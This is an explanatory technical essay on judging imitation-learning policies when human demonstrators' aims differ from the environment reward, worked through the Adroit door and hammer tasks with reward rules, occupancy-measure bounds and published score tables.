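# Judging imitation policies when the demonstrator's goal differs from the environment's reward

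## Demonstrators, environment rewards and learned scores

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person or another program performing it. The performer is called the demonstrator, and the learning program is called the imitator. Engineers use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to write as a formula. The method is now routine in robotics. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists it as a core component in training vision-language-action models, the large neural networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements.

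In simulation, researchers can usually evaluate a trained imitator using the environment reward, a number that the task's designers define for each step of an attempt. They add up these numbers and compare the imitator's total with the demonstrator's. This comparison makes sense if the demonstrator was trying to do what the environment rewards, but people giving demonstrations may have been trying to do something slightly different.

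Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, built a set of tasks for Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 separately controlled joint movements. In one task, the hand must undo a stiff latch and swing a door open. The task is complete when the door touches a stopper at the far end of its swing. Researchers still use this task, for instance in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026). In the 2017 work, people gave demonstrations in virtual reality, wearing a headset and a glove that recorded their finger movements. Suppose a person opens the door, decides that it is open enough, and stops. An imitator trained on that person learns to stop there too. But the environment reward is highest when the door is fully open, so the imitator gets a lower score for copying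 the demonstrator accurately.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a much larger study that trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in one family of imitation methods. Two of the ten tasks, the door task and a hammering task, used human recordings. The researchers remark that the environment reward in those tasks "is not exactly what the human demonstrator optimized". They give the door task as an example, where a person might stop slightly before reaching the highest reward. They still consider the environment reward a reasonable metric and use it to grade every policy in the study.

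The remark about the door is a conjecture, and the passage tests neither it nor the judgement that follows. Replaying the recordings to see where people stopped is not straightforward, because they contain what the policy observes and not the full state of the simulator. The judgement is plausible, since a policy that never undoes the latch has failed by anyone's standard. It matters because one of the study's main findings depends on it. The study found that the methods that do best with human demonstrations differ from those that do best with machine-made ones, and it measured performance by environment reward.

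### The basic terms, on a toy door

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the angle of the door and the position of each finger. An action is what the hand does next. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states, often with some randomness. An episode is one complete attempt. The reward is the number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Training algorithms often shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. Orsini and colleagues leave out the discount when they grade policies, and so does the example here.

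In this example, a door can be shut, ajar or wide open. At each step a policy either pushes, which moves the door one position further, or waits. The reward for a step is 0 if the door is shut at the start of that step, 1 if it is ajar and 5 if it is wide open. Episodes last five steps. A policy that pushes twice and then waits collects 0 + 1 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 16. A policy that pushes once and then waits collects 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

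The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each combination of state and action. For the policy that pushes twice, it is one visit to "shut, push", one to "ajar, push" and three to "wide open, wait". Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a general definition for a policy $\pi$, which is equivalent to this sum:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots$$

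Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The expected return is then the sum of visits times rewards, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. In the toy door example, 1×0 + 1×1 + 3×5 again gives 16. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under any reward function.

Suppose the demonstrator wanted a gap to slip through and did not want to push more than necessary, so one push was exactly right. An imitator that copies the demonstrator faithfully gets the same return of 4. An imitator that pushes twice gets 16, even though the demonstrator would have thought the second push pointless.

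### Where discriminators and learned reward models come from

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning. A neural network learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state, as an image classifier learns to predict labels. Ho and Ermon explain that its weakness is compounding errors, because a small mistake takes the imitator into a state that the recordings contain few examples of, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Cloning neither uses nor learns a reward. Its only built-in score is the prediction error, which measures agreement with the demonstrator's actions, not success at a task such as opening a door.

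Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make a demonstrator's behaviour the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a lot of it. Most algorithms start with a candidate reward, work out how a policy pursuing it would behave, compare that behaviour with the recorded demonstrations and adjust the reward. The result is a learned reward model, a function that can score any state or trajectory, including ones the demonstrator never visited. Researchers also fit such models to people's rankings or ratings of behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two motives for inverse reinforcement learning back to the early literature: to model how people and animals learn, and to supply a reward that a machine can then pursue. A third use is to judge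 an imitator, and the recovered reward would be the right measure for this if it really were what the demonstrator wanted.

Demonstrations do not single out one reward, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. For example, two different rewards perfectly explain the behaviour of the person who pushes the toy door once and waits. The first gives 1 for ajar and 0 for everything else. The second gives 1 for either ajar or wide open and subtracts half a point for each push. A wide-open door is worthless under the first reward but as good as a door ajar under the second. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the recordings whether the overshooting imitator failed or only wasted some effort.

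*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) draws on an older theorem showing that, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged. There are infinitely many such functions, so even unlimited recordings of a flawless demonstrator would leave infinitely many candidate rewards.

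Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains two networks against each other, an imitator and a discriminator, and so avoids searching for a reward that explains the demonstrator. The discriminator is a classifier that takes states and actions from both the imitator and the demonstrator and outputs $D$, its estimated probability that a given sample came from the demonstrator. The imitator acts for a while, the discriminator is updated on the new samples, and then a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the imitator to increase a reward computed from $D$. One common choice is $-\ln(1-D)$, which increases with $D$. The sum of this reward over an episode is the imitation return.

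Training produces a score of this sort to move the imitator's occupancy measure towards the demonstrator's, not to grade the policy. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which refined the method, notes that the score might not correspond to any true reward. Fu and colleagues point out that once the imitator matches the demonstrator perfectly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it no longer distinguishes one behaviour from another.

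### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The demonstrator's objective is what the person or program was trying to achieve, including aims such as saving time and effort. When the demonstrator is a person, nobody has usually written the objective down.

A task's designers write its environment reward, which Rajeswaran and colleagues describe as a measure of task progress. They write that the reward would ideally just register completion, but in practice designers may have to add hints about how to do the task, or the learning algorithm makes no progress. The reward therefore reflects both what the designers count as completing the task and whatever helped the algorithm learn it.

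A learned score is any score from a trained model, whether a discriminator or a learned reward model. It depends on the recordings, the network's design and, for a discriminator, the particular imitator it trained against. The model's only information about the demonstrator's objective comes from the demonstrator's behaviour, which also reflects other things. For example, Orsini and colleagues mention people who sit idle for a while, perhaps thinking about what to do next. A discriminator trained on those recordings will tend to treat idling as a mark of the demonstrator, even though idling was not part of the demonstrator's goal.

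Much of the research literature could ignore these distinctions because its demonstrators were programs. For the simulated walking and running tasks in their study, Orsini and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on the environment reward and recorded its behavior as demonstrations. Rajeswaran and colleagues did something similar for an Adroit task in which the hand turns a pen. People found the task hard to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so the researchers used a program trained on a reward with added hints. When a program learns from the same reward that is later used to grade its imitators, its objective is the environment reward. The program may still perform poorly, but the return measures that shortfall. Learned scores also have a sound target, because an imitator that reproduces the program's occupancy measure also reproduces its return.

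Nothing guarantees that a human demonstrator is pursuing the environment's reward, but imitation research usually assumes it. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) explicitly assumes that the demonstrator is trying, possibly without success, to optimise the true reward. This allows for a demonstrator who lacks skill but not for one with a different goal, unless "true reward" means whatever the demonstrator had in mind. In that case, the evaluator has no justification for substituting the simulator's score.

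Human demonstrations differ from the behavior the environment rewards in several ways. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that some researchers record themselves, with no guarantee that they show the best solution, and that demonstrations can leave out secondary goals such as safety. It can be hard to tell from the return alone whether a demonstrator had a different aim or failed at the task. For example, some of the human hammering demonstrations have low returns, and Orsini and colleagues suspect, but do not confirm, that those attempts failed.

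The difference between the environment reward and the person's own objective would be harmless if the imitator matched the person's occupancy measure exactly. It would then do as well as the person by every standard that depends only on states and actions, including both of these.

The mismatch between the demonstrator's goal and the environment's reward does harm because imitators are inexact, which is almost unavoidable in the Adroit door task. The human demonstrators ended each episode when they judged the task complete, so some recordings are shorter than 200 steps and others longer, but the imitator must act for exactly 200. Orsini and colleagues concede that matching the demonstrators' distribution of states may be impossible. The imitator therefore has to do something the demonstrator did not do, if only after the point where the demonstrator would have stopped. It might hold the door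 in place, push it to the stopper or let it swing back. The environment reward ranks these continuations, and the demonstrator might have ranked them differently or not cared.

### Two questions for the evaluator

Gavenski and colleagues found that reward-based measures are the most common way to grade imitators, and they question requiring a reward function to judge agents that learn without one. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object to the related habit of using the environment reward to choose which trained policy to keep. They argue that imitation is meant for tasks where no accurate reward exists, and that if one did exist, engineers could train on it directly. Yet when they compare substitutes for environment return, they too use it as the gold standard. Their demonstrators were programs, which makes this choice much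 easier to defend than it would be with human demonstrators.

Judging an imitator of human behaviour therefore raises two questions. The first is whether environment return can still be used to distinguish good imitators from bad ones when the demonstrator had a different goal. The second is whether a discriminator or a learned reward model is a suitable replacement if return is unreliable or only partly reliable for this purpose.

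## Finding out what the demonstrator was trying to do

An evaluator can learn a lot about a demonstrator's objective before seeing any imitator's score, by examining the reward rules, the recording conditions, the last moments of each demonstration and any attempts that went wrong. Most of this evidence is public for the Adroit door task. It shows that the human demonstrators were not maximising the environment return, although the clearest sign of this differs from the example Orsini and colleagues gave.

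### Reading the reward rules

The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the task, lists three bonuses in its *Adroit Door* documentation that depend on how far the door's hinge has turned. A step earns a bonus of 2 if the angle is above 0.2 radians (about 11°), 8 if it is above 1.0 (about 57°) and 10 if it is above 1.35 (about 77°). The reward also includes small penalties for the distance between the palm and the handle, for fast joint movements and for how far the door is from fully open.

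A wide-open door earns the sum of all three bonuses, which is 20 per step, rather than 10, although this is unclear from the list alone. Orsini and colleagues report an average return of 2,882 for the program whose recordings serve as the machine-made demonstrations. Over 200 steps, that is 14.4 per step, which would be impossible if a step could earn at most 10. The formula in Rajeswaran and colleagues' supplementary notes also adds the bonuses together.

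| Hinge angle in radians | Total bonus per step |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 1.35 | 10 |
| Above 1.35 | 20 |

The penalties are tiny by comparison. The penalty for the door's angle is a tenth of the squared distance from fully open (1.57 radians, or 90 degrees). The penalty for a shut door is therefore about 0.25 per step, or 49 points over an episode, which is most of the −56 that a random policy averages.

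If a person does stop slightly early, as conjectured, this either halves the reward or barely changes it, depending on whether the door has passed the threshold at 1.35 radians. Someone who leaves the door at 1.3 radians earns 10 per step, while someone who leaves it at 1.4 earns 20, even though the two positions are less than 6 degrees apart. Pushing the door from 1.4 radians to fully open adds only about 0.003 per step.

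An evaluator should also check which version of the rules applies. In the supplementary notes, the bonus of 2 starts at 1.2 radians instead of 0.2. This may be a misprint, since it would put the threshold for the smallest bonus between the thresholds for the two larger ones. The notes also define success as a hinge angle above 1.4, so a policy that holds the door at 1.37 collects every bonus and still fails. The recordings contain the reward and the hinge angle at every step, so plotting one against the other would show where the reward jumps and therefore which thresholds were used.

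The word "sparse" is also confusing because it refers to two different rewards. In the Farama Foundation's sparse variant, a step earns 10 if the environment counts it as a success and −0.1 otherwise. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the word for the graded bonuses. Both versions reward a policy at every step, so both favour opening the door quickly and keeping it open. In the Farama variant, a policy that succeeds after 50 steps and holds the door open for the remaining 150 gets 1,495, while one that succeeds after 150 steps and holds it open for the remaining 50 gets 485. Someone who only wanted the door open might consider the two policies equally good.

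### Comparing the demonstrator's situation with the imitator's

The next step is to list what the demonstrator could do that the imitator cannot. In the door task, the people had a stop option and, as Orsini and colleagues note, no time limit. Each extra step beside a wide-open door would have added nearly 20 to their return, so anyone trying to maximise that return would never have ended the episode. The people did end it, so whatever angle the door had reached, they were pursuing something else. They may have wanted to finish the task and move on, or they may have been told to stop once the door was open.

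This argument holds even if no one stops short of the highest reward. It also applies to the hammer task, where people ended their own episodes too and a fully driven nail earns a large bonus at every step. The stop option's effect on inferring a reward from the recordings is a separate problem.

The human demonstrations also differ in length from the imitator's attempts. For the door task, de Lazcano's *Human* lists 25 demonstrations totaling 6,729 steps, an average of 269, while the imitator has only 200. The documentation gives the default limit as 200 in one place and 50 in another, but the settings stored with the dataset confirm 200. An imitator moving at the person's pace would run out of time about 69 steps before the end of an average demonstration. It would have time left after the point where the person stopped only if the demonstration was shorter than 200 steps or the imitator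 moved faster than the person did.

The demonstrator and the imitator also have different information. A person opening the door in virtual reality could not feel it reach the stopper and had to judge by eye, while the imitator receives the hinge angle as a number. A person who meant to open the door all the way might have left it at 75 degrees by mistake, which would look deliberate from the final angle alone.

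Some of the movement in the recordings did not come from the person. Rajeswaran and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.1 radians to the hand's actuators at every step, so that a policy trained on the data would see a wider range of situations. Small, jerky movements that look to an evaluator like hesitation or carelessness may be this noise.

The demonstrator's identity is also worth checking. The catalogue page for the pen data, which de Lazcano also titled *Human*, describes 25 human demonstrations taken from the original project's repository, but Rajeswaran and colleagues write that they used a trained program for that task. The episode lengths fit their account, averaging exactly 200 steps, as one would expect from a program running for a fixed time. The Farama Foundation's *Door* describes a further dataset for the door task, called "cloned". Half of it comes from an imitation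 policy trained on both the human and the machine-made demonstrations, and the other half consists of demonstrations, so the dataset as a whole does not reflect a single objective.

The instructions given to the demonstrators would be the most direct evidence of their objective. Rajeswaran and colleagues' description of the recording sessions covers the glove, the headset and the number of demonstrations, but not what they asked people to do. Anyone collecting new demonstrations can avoid this gap by saving the instructions with the data.

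### Looking at how the recordings end

An evaluator could test the conjecture about early stopping using only the last observation of each recording, which shows where the person left the door. Each observation in the door task contains 39 numbers. Counting from zero, number 28 is the hinge angle, although the documentation mistakenly gives its unit as one of angular velocity. The hinge angle is safer to use than number 38, a flag for whether the door is open, because the documentation does not give the angle at which the flag changes.

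Published accounts of the data do not report these final angles. The dataset pages list numbers of steps and episodes, and neither Rajeswaran and colleagues nor Orsini and colleagues say where the door came to rest. The conjecture therefore remains open, but it is simple to test. If most doors end between 1.0 and 1.35 radians, people were stopping at a point that counts as half finished under the reward. If most end above 1.35, stopping short of fully open made almost no difference to the reward per step, and a low return could only be explained by the shorter time spent beside the open door.

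The door's final angle can mislead if the door swings back after the person lets go. It also helps to record the largest angle, the number of steps between the door passing 1.35 radians and the end of the episode, and the distance between palm and handle. If the hand has moved away from an open door, the person had probably finished. If the hand is still pulling at the handle, that suggests the person gave up or the recording was incomplete.

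Watching the demonstrations is easier than Orsini and colleagues suggest. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the first release already included joint positions and velocities for every step. The second release added the door's position. Together, these are the values needed to restore a moment in the simulator, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. The DAPG project's original code repository, *hand_dapg*, also includes a script for viewing demonstrations.

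Rajeswaran and colleagues describe all 25 demonstrations for each task as successful, which is some indirect evidence against the conjecture. If they applied their own success test to the door recordings, every person opened the door beyond 1.4 radians and reached the highest bonus. They do not say whether they used that test or judged success by eye, so an early stop is less likely but not ruled out.

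### Finding failed attempts

The same description conflicts with the earlier suspicion that some hammer demonstrations failed. In this task, the hand must pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* lists a bonus of 25 per step when the nail is within 2 centimetres of its target and 75 when it is within 1 centimetre, plus 2 for lifting the hammer. Penalties apply while the hand is far from the hammer, the hammer is far from the nail or the nail is still sticking out. Rajeswaran and colleagues again give different thresholds in their notes, with the bonus of 75 starting at 10 centimetres. Their success test requires the nail to be within 1 centimetre.

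A low return could mean that the person never hit the nail, or that someone had cut the recording into pieces. The human hammer data contain 25 demonstrations with 11,310 steps, according to de Lazcano's page for the task. TensorFlow lists 70 episodes in the first release, which Orsini and colleagues used. If these are the same demonstrations in smaller pieces, some pieces may show a person reaching for the hammer and end before the first blow. A reader couldn't tell from their low returns whether the person succeeded.

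The door data show a similar pattern. The first release has 50 episodes and the second has 25, but the files are almost the same size (3.36 and 3.42 mebibytes). The larger file also stores the door's position, which would account for the small difference, so the first release probably contains the same 25 recordings split into 50 episodes. Cutting recordings every 200 steps could produce about the right number of episodes for both tasks, but Orsini and colleagues describe some demonstrations as longer than 200 steps, so the cause is unclear. They also found that the human pen data consisted of one very long trajectory, while de Lazcano's later version has 25 episodes. An evaluator should therefore check where episodes begin and end before deciding that any failed.

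Orsini and colleagues report the following average returns for the demonstrations:

| Task | People | Trained program | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 796 | 2,882 | −56 |
| Hammer | 3,071 | 12,794 | −274 |

The people's average is 28% of the program's on the door task and 24% on the hammer task. It is tempting to read these figures as a measure of how much worse the people were, or of how different their goals were. They cannot support either reading, because quite different sets of demonstrations would produce the same average. Leaving the penalties aside, a return of about 800 on the door task could arise in any of these ways:

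- A person opens the door wide, considers the job done and ends the episode 40 steps later, earning 20 for each of those steps.
- A person considers a door at 1.2 radians open enough and stays there for 80 steps, earning 10 for each.
- A demonstrator wants exactly what the environment rewards but is slow, and has the door wide open for only the last 40 steps of a 200-step episode.
- About 29% of the attempts go as well as the trained program's and the rest never open the door. In this case the average is 796 even with the penalties included.

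The first two demonstrators have a different objective from the environment's, the third is slow, and the last often fails. Slowness is unlikely to explain a low return in a complete human recording, because there was no time limit and a slow person could have continued for as long as necessary. It could still explain the low return of a piece cut off after a fixed number of steps.

The averages may not describe complete demonstrations. If 796 is the average over all 50 pieces of the door data, a whole recording would earn about 1,592 on average. The same calculation for the 70 hammer pieces gives about 8,600 per recording. These figures would still be below the program's averages, but by much less. Comparing totals also ignores the difference in length. *Expert* lists exactly 200 steps per episode for the trained program's hammer data, while the human hammer recordings average 452.

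An evaluator can learn more from the distribution of individual returns than from their average. If some attempts failed, the returns may fall into two groups, one near the random policy's score and one much higher. If everyone stopped at the same comfortable angle, the reward in the last step should be close to 10 in nearly every recording. The evaluator can check for both patterns using the rewards already stored in the dataset.

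### Five kinds of gap and their signs

A demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the environment's highest return for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same recording.

| Gap | Sign in the recordings | What the Adroit evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A different threshold for success | Final angles cluster at a value that earns only part of the bonus, and the hand has let go or come to rest | Possible for the door; the final angles would settle it |
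| Early stopping | The door passes the last threshold and the episode ends soon afterwards | Very likely, because people could stop whenever they considered the task complete |
| A cost of time or effort | People accept a smaller angle when an attempt has already taken a long time or the door is in an awkward position | Unknown; comparing final angles with episode lengths and door positions would test it |
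| Failed attempts | Final states vary widely, and the hand is often still struggling with the latch or hammer when the episode ends | Suspected for the hammer, but pieces of successful recordings could look similar |
| A different goal altogether | The recordings consistently reach an outcome that the reward ignores or penalises | Unlikely, given that Rajeswaran and colleagues call all the demonstrations successful |

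Early stopping and a wish to save time are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since a person who wants to save time will also tend to stop early. A lack of skill can look like either. If the demonstrator is available, the evaluator can ask for a few more recordings in which the person pushes the door to the stopper and holds it there. A person who does this easily probably chose to stop in the earlier recordings. If the person struggles, poor control or the lack of touch is a better explanation.

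## What environment return says about an imitator

An exact copy of the demonstrator earns the same return as the demonstrator under any reward, so an imitator with a clearly different return must have behaved differently. The return cannot show whether the difference is an improvement, because that depends on what the demonstrator wanted.

### How far return can move when behaviour changes

Let $\rho_E$ be the demonstrator's occupancy measure and $\rho_\pi$ the imitator's. The gap between their returns is

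$$R(\pi)-R(\pi_E)=\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\bigr)\,r(s,a)$$

If the occupancy measures agree everywhere, every bracket is zero, so the gap is zero for any reward. Ho and Ermon draw on the result that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy. An exact match would therefore mean that the imitator had learned the demonstrator's own policy.

If the measures differ, no term in the sum can exceed the largest reward times the size of its bracket. Adding up the terms gives a limit on the gap:

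$$|R(\pi)-R(\pi_E)|\le r_{\max}\sum_{s,a}|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)|$$

The sum on the right is the distance between the two measures. When both episodes have the same length and no reward is negative, the bound holds with half that distance, because every visit the imitator adds in one place is missing from another. In the toy door example, the policy that pushes twice differs from the policy that pushes once in four of its five visits. The largest reward is 5, so the returns can differ by at most 20, and the actual difference is 12.

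*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves the same limit for discounted, non-negative rewards. The gap in return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between the two measures after each is scaled to sum to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the door task's top bonus of 20, the limit is 2,000 times the distance. An imitator within 0.05 of the demonstrator would have a discounted return within 100 points of the demonstrator's.

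Matching the demonstrator's actions, as behavioural cloning does, gives a weaker guarantee about return than matching its occupancy measure, as adversarial imitation does. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) shows that, for a given size of error, the bound on the gap in return grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ for cloning and with $1/(1-\gamma)$ for adversarial imitation. At $\gamma = 0.99$ those factors are 10,000 and 100. The paper also gives a small example in which the squared factor is unavoidable. A cloned policy can therefore predict the demonstrator's actions well and still earn a very different return, because its errors compound.

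An evaluator can also use the limit in reverse. Dividing the gap in return by the largest reward gives a minimum for the distance between the two measures. This matters for the normalised score, which rescales return so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrations' average gets 1:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{R(\pi)-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{demonstrations}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

Gavenski and colleagues observe that a score above 1 might mean the policy has not learned the teacher's exact behaviour. If the score is calculated from expected returns, any value other than 1 rules out an exact match. Measured scores are averages over a limited number of episodes, so a score of 1.01 could easily be due to chance, but a score of 3 could not.

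An imitator can score exactly 1 while behaving very differently from the demonstrator, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the two behave alike. If a demonstrator earned 320 on the Adroit door task, an imitator that did nothing for 184 steps and then had the door wide open for the last 16 would also earn 320.

### Matching features

The equal-return argument is older than adversarial imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the demonstrator's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. In the paper's driving example, the features might include whether the car is in the middle lane and whether it has just hit another car. If $\phi(s)$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, the reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$ and a policy's expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$, called the policy's feature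 expectations, is the average discounted total of each feature under the policy.

Suppose the imitator's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, measured as an ordinary straight-line distance. For any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\epsilon$$

The imitator then does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's real weights, even though those weights are unknown. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the true reward and that the guarantee holds anyway, provided the features are right. If the true reward contains something the features miss, the imitator's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest amount missed in any state.

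The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from a blog on AI control, that an imitator of this kind will never outperform the demonstrator and will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. For example, if one of the features records whether the hand is at rest, the imitator has to match the time people spent idle. The guarantee covers all possible weights, including weights that nobody holds, so the method cannot treat a habit as less important than the task.

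Christiano also describes how an imitator that can't match the demonstrator exactly can end up with a low return. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the learning program can't do reliably. The classifier learns to recognize the human by the stars, so the program is trained to pursue them and ends with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. Imitating the demonstrator preserves return only when the remaining difference in behavior is small.

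On the door task, environment return is a weighted sum of this kind, apart from small penalties. It adds the numbers of steps the hinge spends past 0.2, 1.0 and 1.35 radians, weighted by 2, 8 and 10 respectively. An imitator that matched the demonstrator on these three counts would also match its return. The separate counts are more informative than their weighted total, as a worked example shows.

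### Four trajectories on the door task

Suppose a person takes 70 steps to reach the handle and undo the latch. The hinge is past 0.2 radians during steps 71 to 80 and past 1.0 from step 81. At step 110 the door stands at 1.3 radians, which is all the person wanted, and the person ends the episode. Three imitators learn from this person, and each must act for 200 steps:

- Imitator A does exactly what the person did and then holds the door at 1.3 radians until time runs out.
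- Imitator B does the same up to step 110 but keeps pushing, passes 1.35 radians at step 116 and holds the door there.
- Imitator C makes the same movements at half the speed. At step 200 it has got as far as the person had at step 100, so the door never reaches 1.3 radians.

The returns below count the bonuses only. The normalised scores use the random policy's return of −56 from the real task.

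| Policy | Steps past 0.2 rad | Steps past 1.0 rad | Steps past 1.35 rad | Return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 40 | 30 | 0 | 320 | 1 |
| A | 130 | 120 | 0 | 1,220 | 3.39 |
| B | 130 | 120 | 85 | 2,070 | 5.65 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 440 | 1.32 |

Imitator A is as faithful as the rules allow, yet it scores more than three times as much as the demonstrator. The whole difference comes from the 90 steps after the demonstrator stopped, at 10 points each. B scores higher than A because it pushes the door about 3 degrees further, which this demonstrator had no use for. B scores 1,750 points more than the demonstrator, and dividing by 20 gives at least 88 extra visits to states that the demonstrator visited less often. The true number is 90, so in this case the return alone gives a close estimate of how much B added.

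C's return is the most misleading of the three. C fails to complete the task but earns a higher return than the demonstrator, because it moves slowly and spends longer in the range where each step earns 10. An evaluator who took a score of 1 to mean "as good as the demonstrator" would pass it.

This person would probably rank A first, B a close second and C last. The order by return is B, A, C. C is the worst imitator in both rankings, but the demonstrator's return is even lower than C's.

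### Imitators that outscored the people they copied

Scores like these occur in practice. Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step of each to make the tasks harder. They first tried 12,083 random combinations of design choices per task, dropped the options that clearly did badly, and then tried another 25,334. For each combination and task, they trained one policy and tested it ten times during training, averaging the environment return over 50 episodes each time.

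The final normalised scores in the second round were as follows. A score in the 99% row, for example, is at least as high as the scores of 99% of the combinations.

| Position among all combinations | Door, human data | Hammer, human data | Door, machine data | Hammer, machine data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| 99% | 2.29 | 3.04 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
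| Best | 3.73 | 5.55 | 1.16 | 1.45 |

Most combinations did poorly with human data, but the best scores were far above 1, at 3.73 on the door task and 5.55 on the hammer task. These correspond to raw returns of about 3,122 and 18,291, which are higher than the average returns of the trained programs that supplied the machine-made demonstrations (2,882 and 12,794).

The human-data scores look much better than the machine-data scores only because the human demonstrators' returns were low. On the door task, the best policy trained on machine data scored just 1.16, but its raw return was about 3,352, higher than the 3,122 of the best policy trained on human data. On the hammer task, the returns were 18,675 for machine data and 18,291 for human data. The best imitators of people and of programs earned roughly the same return, although their demonstrators' returns were very different.

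The imitators had no way to stop, so holding the door open after the point where people stopped must account for some of the excess, but it cannot account for all of it. A policy earns at most 10 per step while the door is below 1.35 radians, or 2,000 over a 200-step episode. To average 3,122, it must have the door open beyond that angle for at least 112 steps, which leaves at most 88 for reaching the handle, undoing the latch and pulling.

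People were much slower. Their complete recordings average 269 steps. Even on the more generous reading of the data, in which a whole recording earns about 1,592, the door was wide open for only about 80 of those steps, so the average person needed around 190 steps to open it fully. An imitator that matched that pace and then held the door open would have had about ten steps left to collect the top bonus. The best policy was more than twice as fast as the average person, though it may have copied mainly the quickest demonstrators.

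The hammer figures are even stronger evidence of speed. A return of 18,291 is possible only if the bonuses for driving the nail add together, to a maximum of 102 per step. The nail must then have been fully driven for at least 172 of the 200 steps, so the policy drove it in 28 steps or fewer on average, while the human hammer recordings average 452 steps.

Orsini and colleagues found that, with human data, discriminators did better when they were given states without actions. They think this may be because the difference in episode length forces the imitator to repeat a similar movement at a different speed.

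Luck may also have raised the top score of 3.73, because it is the highest of more than 25,000 results, each from a single training run, and the highest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. But the top 1% of combinations, about 253 policies, all scored 2.29 or more on the door task, and luck doesn't explain why so many policies doubled the human demonstrators' return. The separate first round also produced best scores of 2.82 on the door and 5.39 on the hammer.

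Searching thousands of policies for the highest environment return also tends to select policies that departed from the demonstrator in whatever direction earns reward, which here means opening the door sooner, wider and for longer. More test episodes would not remove this effect. The researchers had also used environment return to decide which options to drop after the first round, so the second round started from choices that already favoured such policies.

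### When return gives the demonstrator's ranking

The researchers defend environment return as a reasonable metric, and their defence holds up well for both very low and very high returns. A policy that never undoes the latch stays near −56. No attempt can earn more than 4,000, so a policy that averages 3,122 must have opened the door in at least 78% of its attempts. The real share is probably higher, since the hand needs time to reach the handle.

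The defence is weaker for mid-range returns. At the people's average return of 796, a normalised score of 1, the same calculation guarantees only that the door opened in at least a fifth of the attempts. A policy that has the door wide open after 50 steps in half of its attempts and never moves it in the other half has an average return of about 1,500. Imitator A, which opens the door to 1.3 radians every time, gets 1,220. An evaluator who went by return would therefore choose the policy that fails half the time, even though A is the better choice for someone who needs the door open.

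Many of the study's comparisons fall in this middle range. To compare design choices, the researchers used the 95th percentile of a policy's average score over training, which also favours policies that learn quickly. Across all combinations with human data, that percentile was 0.56 for the door and 0.70 for the hammer. On the door task, 0.56 is a raw return of about 421. A policy would score about that much if it behaved like imitator C in every attempt, or if it matched the trained program in one attempt out of six and failed the rest.

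Return ranks policies as the demonstrator would when the demonstrator's objective is the environment reward, as it is for a program trained on that reward. It also does so when policies open the door at about the same time and to about the same angle, and differ mainly in how often they succeed, because average return then rises with the success rate. The ranking becomes unreliable once policies differ in speed, in final angle or in what they do after the demonstrator would have stopped. Speed is a partial exception, because a demonstrator who disliked wasting time would also favour a faster imitator, although probably not by 20 points for every step saved.

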